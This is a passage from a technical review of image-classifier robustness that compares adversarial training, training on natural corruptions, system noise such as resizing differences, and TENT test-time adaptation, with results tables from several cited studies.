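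Training on other real corruptions helped little with fog either. Yin and colleagues found that it gave 90.6% accuracy on fog, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training. The same procedure raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 94.5%. AutoAugment reached 94.6% on fog and improved on ordinary training for every corruption except pixelation, although its inventors had tuned it only for clean accuracy. This suggests that training on varied transformations carries over better than training on any single type of noise. However, the heat map for AutoAugment still showed some frequencies at which the network was less robust than one trained ordinarily.

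The Fourier analysis also helps explain why removing fine detail is a poor defence against attacks. PGD perturbations for the ordinary network were spread over all frequencies, and those for the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies. An attacker can therefore find errors among the frequencies that JPEG compression leaves intact. A single wave pattern can also cause errors on many images without a search for each one. On ImageNet, adding certain patterns with an l2 norm of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

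### Smaller budgets and transformers

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on corrupted images also depends on the network and the training procedure. Tang and colleagues trained several designs entirely on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. This lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and made the CNNs less robust on ImageNet-C. The clean accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell less, from 66.6% to 60.1%. Both it and MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches using only fully connected layers, became slightly more robust on ImageNet-C.

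They then tried a milder procedure in which half of each batch was clean images and the other half was adversarial versions of them. The following results are for ViT-B/16. The attack scores are the worst-case scores described earlier, and the last column is the standard deviation of accuracy on ImageNet-S in percentage points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacks, small budgets | Attacks, middle budgets | ImageNet-C score | Spread on ImageNet-S |
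|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 30.0 | 0.65 |
| Plain, half adversarial at 16/255 | 70.0% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 42.3 | 0.39 |
| Usual recipe | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| Usual recipe, half adversarial at 0.5/255 | 74.7% | 75.8% | 17.9% | 48.5 | 0.38 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes transformers and MLP-Mixers more robust to all types of noise. The plain network improves most on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-S, but much of that gain may come from reducing overfitting in general. The usual training recipe achieves almost the same scores on both tests without adversarial examples, and dropout alone raised the plain network's ImageNet-C score to 40.5.

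The last two rows are stronger evidence of transfer to natural corruptions. Adding adversarial training with a very small budget to the usual recipe raised the ImageNet-C score by 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. The improvement on ImageNet-S was only 0.03 points, too small to mean much without repeated runs. The worst-case score at the largest attack budgets was 0.002%, so training this way to handle bad weather gives almost no protection from a determined attacker.

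The 16/255 and 0.5/255 experiments used different recipes, so they do not show which budget is best for corruptions. The half-and-half procedure still lowered the clean accuracy of CNNs.

### Training on natural changes

Gulshad and colleagues used a ResNet-152 and five image datasets to test whether robustness to adversarial changes carries over to natural ones, and vice versa. The six natural changes were elastic distortion, a wave-shaped distortion, a dark shape covering part of the image, Gaussian noise, blur and reduced colour saturation. To make the changes comparable, they adjusted each of them, including the adversarial one, until it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points, since a strong blur may be much more harmful than weak noise.

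Adversarial training made the networks worse at handling natural changes. In some cases, such as covered images of birds, the 10-point loss doubled. Part of this decline is a general loss of accuracy, since adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets.

Training on natural changes, by contrast, improved accuracy under attack in every case. It recovered the whole 10-point loss on the bird and car datasets and reduced the loss to 2 or 3 points on two others. Training on elastic distortion, the wave or the covering shape also helped most against other natural changes, while training on Gaussian noise helped least.

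This seems to contradict the finding that training on random noise gives almost no robustness to PGD. The calibration probably explains most of the difference. An attack that lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points must have a tiny budget, since PGD at 8/255 normally reduces it to zero. The attack also took only ten steps. Moving the flat border slightly outward is enough to defeat an attack that could barely reach it before. The results therefore show that training on natural changes helps against very weak attacks, but not that it could replace adversarial training at ordinary budgets.

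### Adversarial training and system noise

The published results on system noise appear to conflict. *SysNoise* reports that, after adversarial training, a ResNet-50 and a RegNetX, both CNNs, lost more accuracy under 80% of the types of system noise, with especially large losses for decoding and resizing. Tang and colleagues also found CNNs less robust to system noise after adversarial training, but found transformers and MLP-Mixers more robust.

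Architecture alone can't explain the conflict, because Wang and colleagues found the opposite for a CNN. They tested ResNet-50 networks from a public collection, each adversarially trained with a different budget, using six resizing methods. The usual method in this table is Pillow's bilinear resizing.

| Training budget | Accuracy, usual method | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
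|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% | 2.27 |
| l2, 0.05 | 75.2% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 1.63 |
| l-infinity, 0.5/255 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 1.07 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 68.3% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 0.57 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 62.2% | 0.65 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 0.42 |

*SysNoise* and Wang and colleagues both write that adversarial training reduced the standard deviation from 1.07 to 0.42 and lowered clean accuracy by 19.2 points. The comparison is misleading because the network with a standard deviation of 1.07 had already been adversarially trained at 0.5/255. Relative to the ordinary network, adversarial training reduced the standard deviation from 2.27 to 0.42 and lowered accuracy with the usual resizing method by 22.5 points.

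The network trained at 8/255 has the lowest standard deviation in the table, but its best accuracy with any resizing method is 17 points below the ordinary network's worst, so it isn't a practical way to deal with resizing differences. The smallest budgets helped slightly. With an l2 budget of 0.05, the lowest accuracy across resizing methods rose by 1.1 points, while accuracy with the usual method fell by only 0.4.

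However, standard deviation and loss of accuracy lead to the same conclusion for these resizing results. The ordinary network lost up to 5.0 points of accuracy when the resizing method changed, and the one trained at 8/255 lost up to 0.6. The choice between these two measures therefore can't explain why *SysNoise* found larger losses.

Whether adversarial training appears helpful or harmful may depend on the reference pipeline. *SysNoise* measures accuracy losses relative to results with NVIDIA's DALI library, and Wang and colleagues also tested their networks with DALI. When they switched from DALI to Pillow, the ordinary ResNet-50 gained about 0.6 points and the one adversarially trained at 8/255 lost about 1.7. Adversarial training thus appears harmful when DALI is the reference and helpful when Pillow's bilinear resizing is. This explanation is uncertain because the two papers tested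 different networks and *SysNoise* may have trained its adversarial networks with another pipeline.

Tang and colleagues do not say whether their finding for CNNs refers to accuracy or to its spread. If it refers to accuracy, the large loss on clean images would be enough to explain it. If it refers to spread, it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. The transformer results are easier to interpret because the plain ViT-B/16 became both more accurate and more consistent under the half-and-half procedure.

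### Other training techniques

Tang and colleagues also tested common training techniques that are not designed to defend against attacks. The next table shows the usual direction of each technique's effect, though individual networks sometimes differed.

| Technique | Adversarial noise | Natural noise | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | Worse | Better | Better |
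| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Dropout, in transformers and MLP-Mixers | Slightly worse | Better | Better |
| Label smoothing, which trains towards less confident answers | Better | Little change | Little change |
| AdamW optimiser, in ResNet and RegNetX | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| AdamW optimiser, in lightweight CNNs | Better | Better | Better |

In four of the seven rows, robustness to natural noise improved but robustness to adversarial noise worsened. For example, pretraining raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, from 3.8% to 23.1%, but reduced the model's robustness to attacks and system noise. Switching from SGD, the standard optimiser, to AdamW was the only technique that improved all three kinds of robustness, but it also made the networks better in general. It raised MobileNetV3's clean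 accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%, so its gains under noise may not reflect any special robustness.

Robustness to one type of system noise does not ensure robustness to another. *SysNoise* tested three augmentation methods designed for natural corruptions, and two combinations of them, on a ResNet-50. None helped with every type of system noise. The methods tended to reduce the losses from different decoders and pooling rules but to increase those from resizing and lower numerical precision.

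### Test-time adaptation

TENT adjusts a network as it processes unlabelled test images, to lower the entropy of its predictions and make them more decisive. It set a record on ImageNet-C when it appeared in 2020. *SysNoise* tested whether TENT also helps with system noise. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, without TENT and then with it.

| Network | Decoding | Resizing | Colour conversion |
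|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 → 4.81 | 0.75 → 4.67 | 0.09 → 3.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39 → 5.58 | 1.48 → 2.26 | 0.07 → 0.77 |
| ViT-Base | 0.61 → 1.71 | 0.43 → 1.07 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.18 → 7.32 | 0.42 → 3.68 | 1.21 → 2.28 |

TENT made almost every accuracy loss larger. *SysNoise* suggests that system noise changes images so little that adapting to it does more harm than good. But TENT may also lower accuracy on unchanged images, and *SysNoise* does not report accuracy with TENT on those images. It measures every loss from the network's original accuracy without TENT, so the losses include any such drop.

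The ResNet-50 results look like a fixed drop of this kind. TENT added 3.8 points to the loss from decoding, 3.9 to the loss from resizing and 3.7 to the loss from colour conversion, although colour conversion had almost no effect by itself. If TENT also lowered the score on clean images by about 3.8 points, system noise would be no more harmful with TENT than without it.

A fixed loss of accuracy from TENT can't explain the results for either MobileNetV2 (the other CNN in the table) or Swin-Tiny. MobileNetV2 lost only 0.77 points in total when TENT was combined with colour conversion. Unless colour conversion improved accuracy, TENT alone can't reduce MobileNetV2's accuracy on clean images by more than that, so at least 4.8 of the 5.58 points it lost with a different decoder must come from the combination of TENT and the decoder. By the same reasoning, so must at least 5 of Swin-Tiny's 7.32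 points. This assumes that *SysNoise* used the same TENT settings for each type of noise. Running TENT on the original images with those settings would directly measure how much accuracy each network loses from TENT alone.
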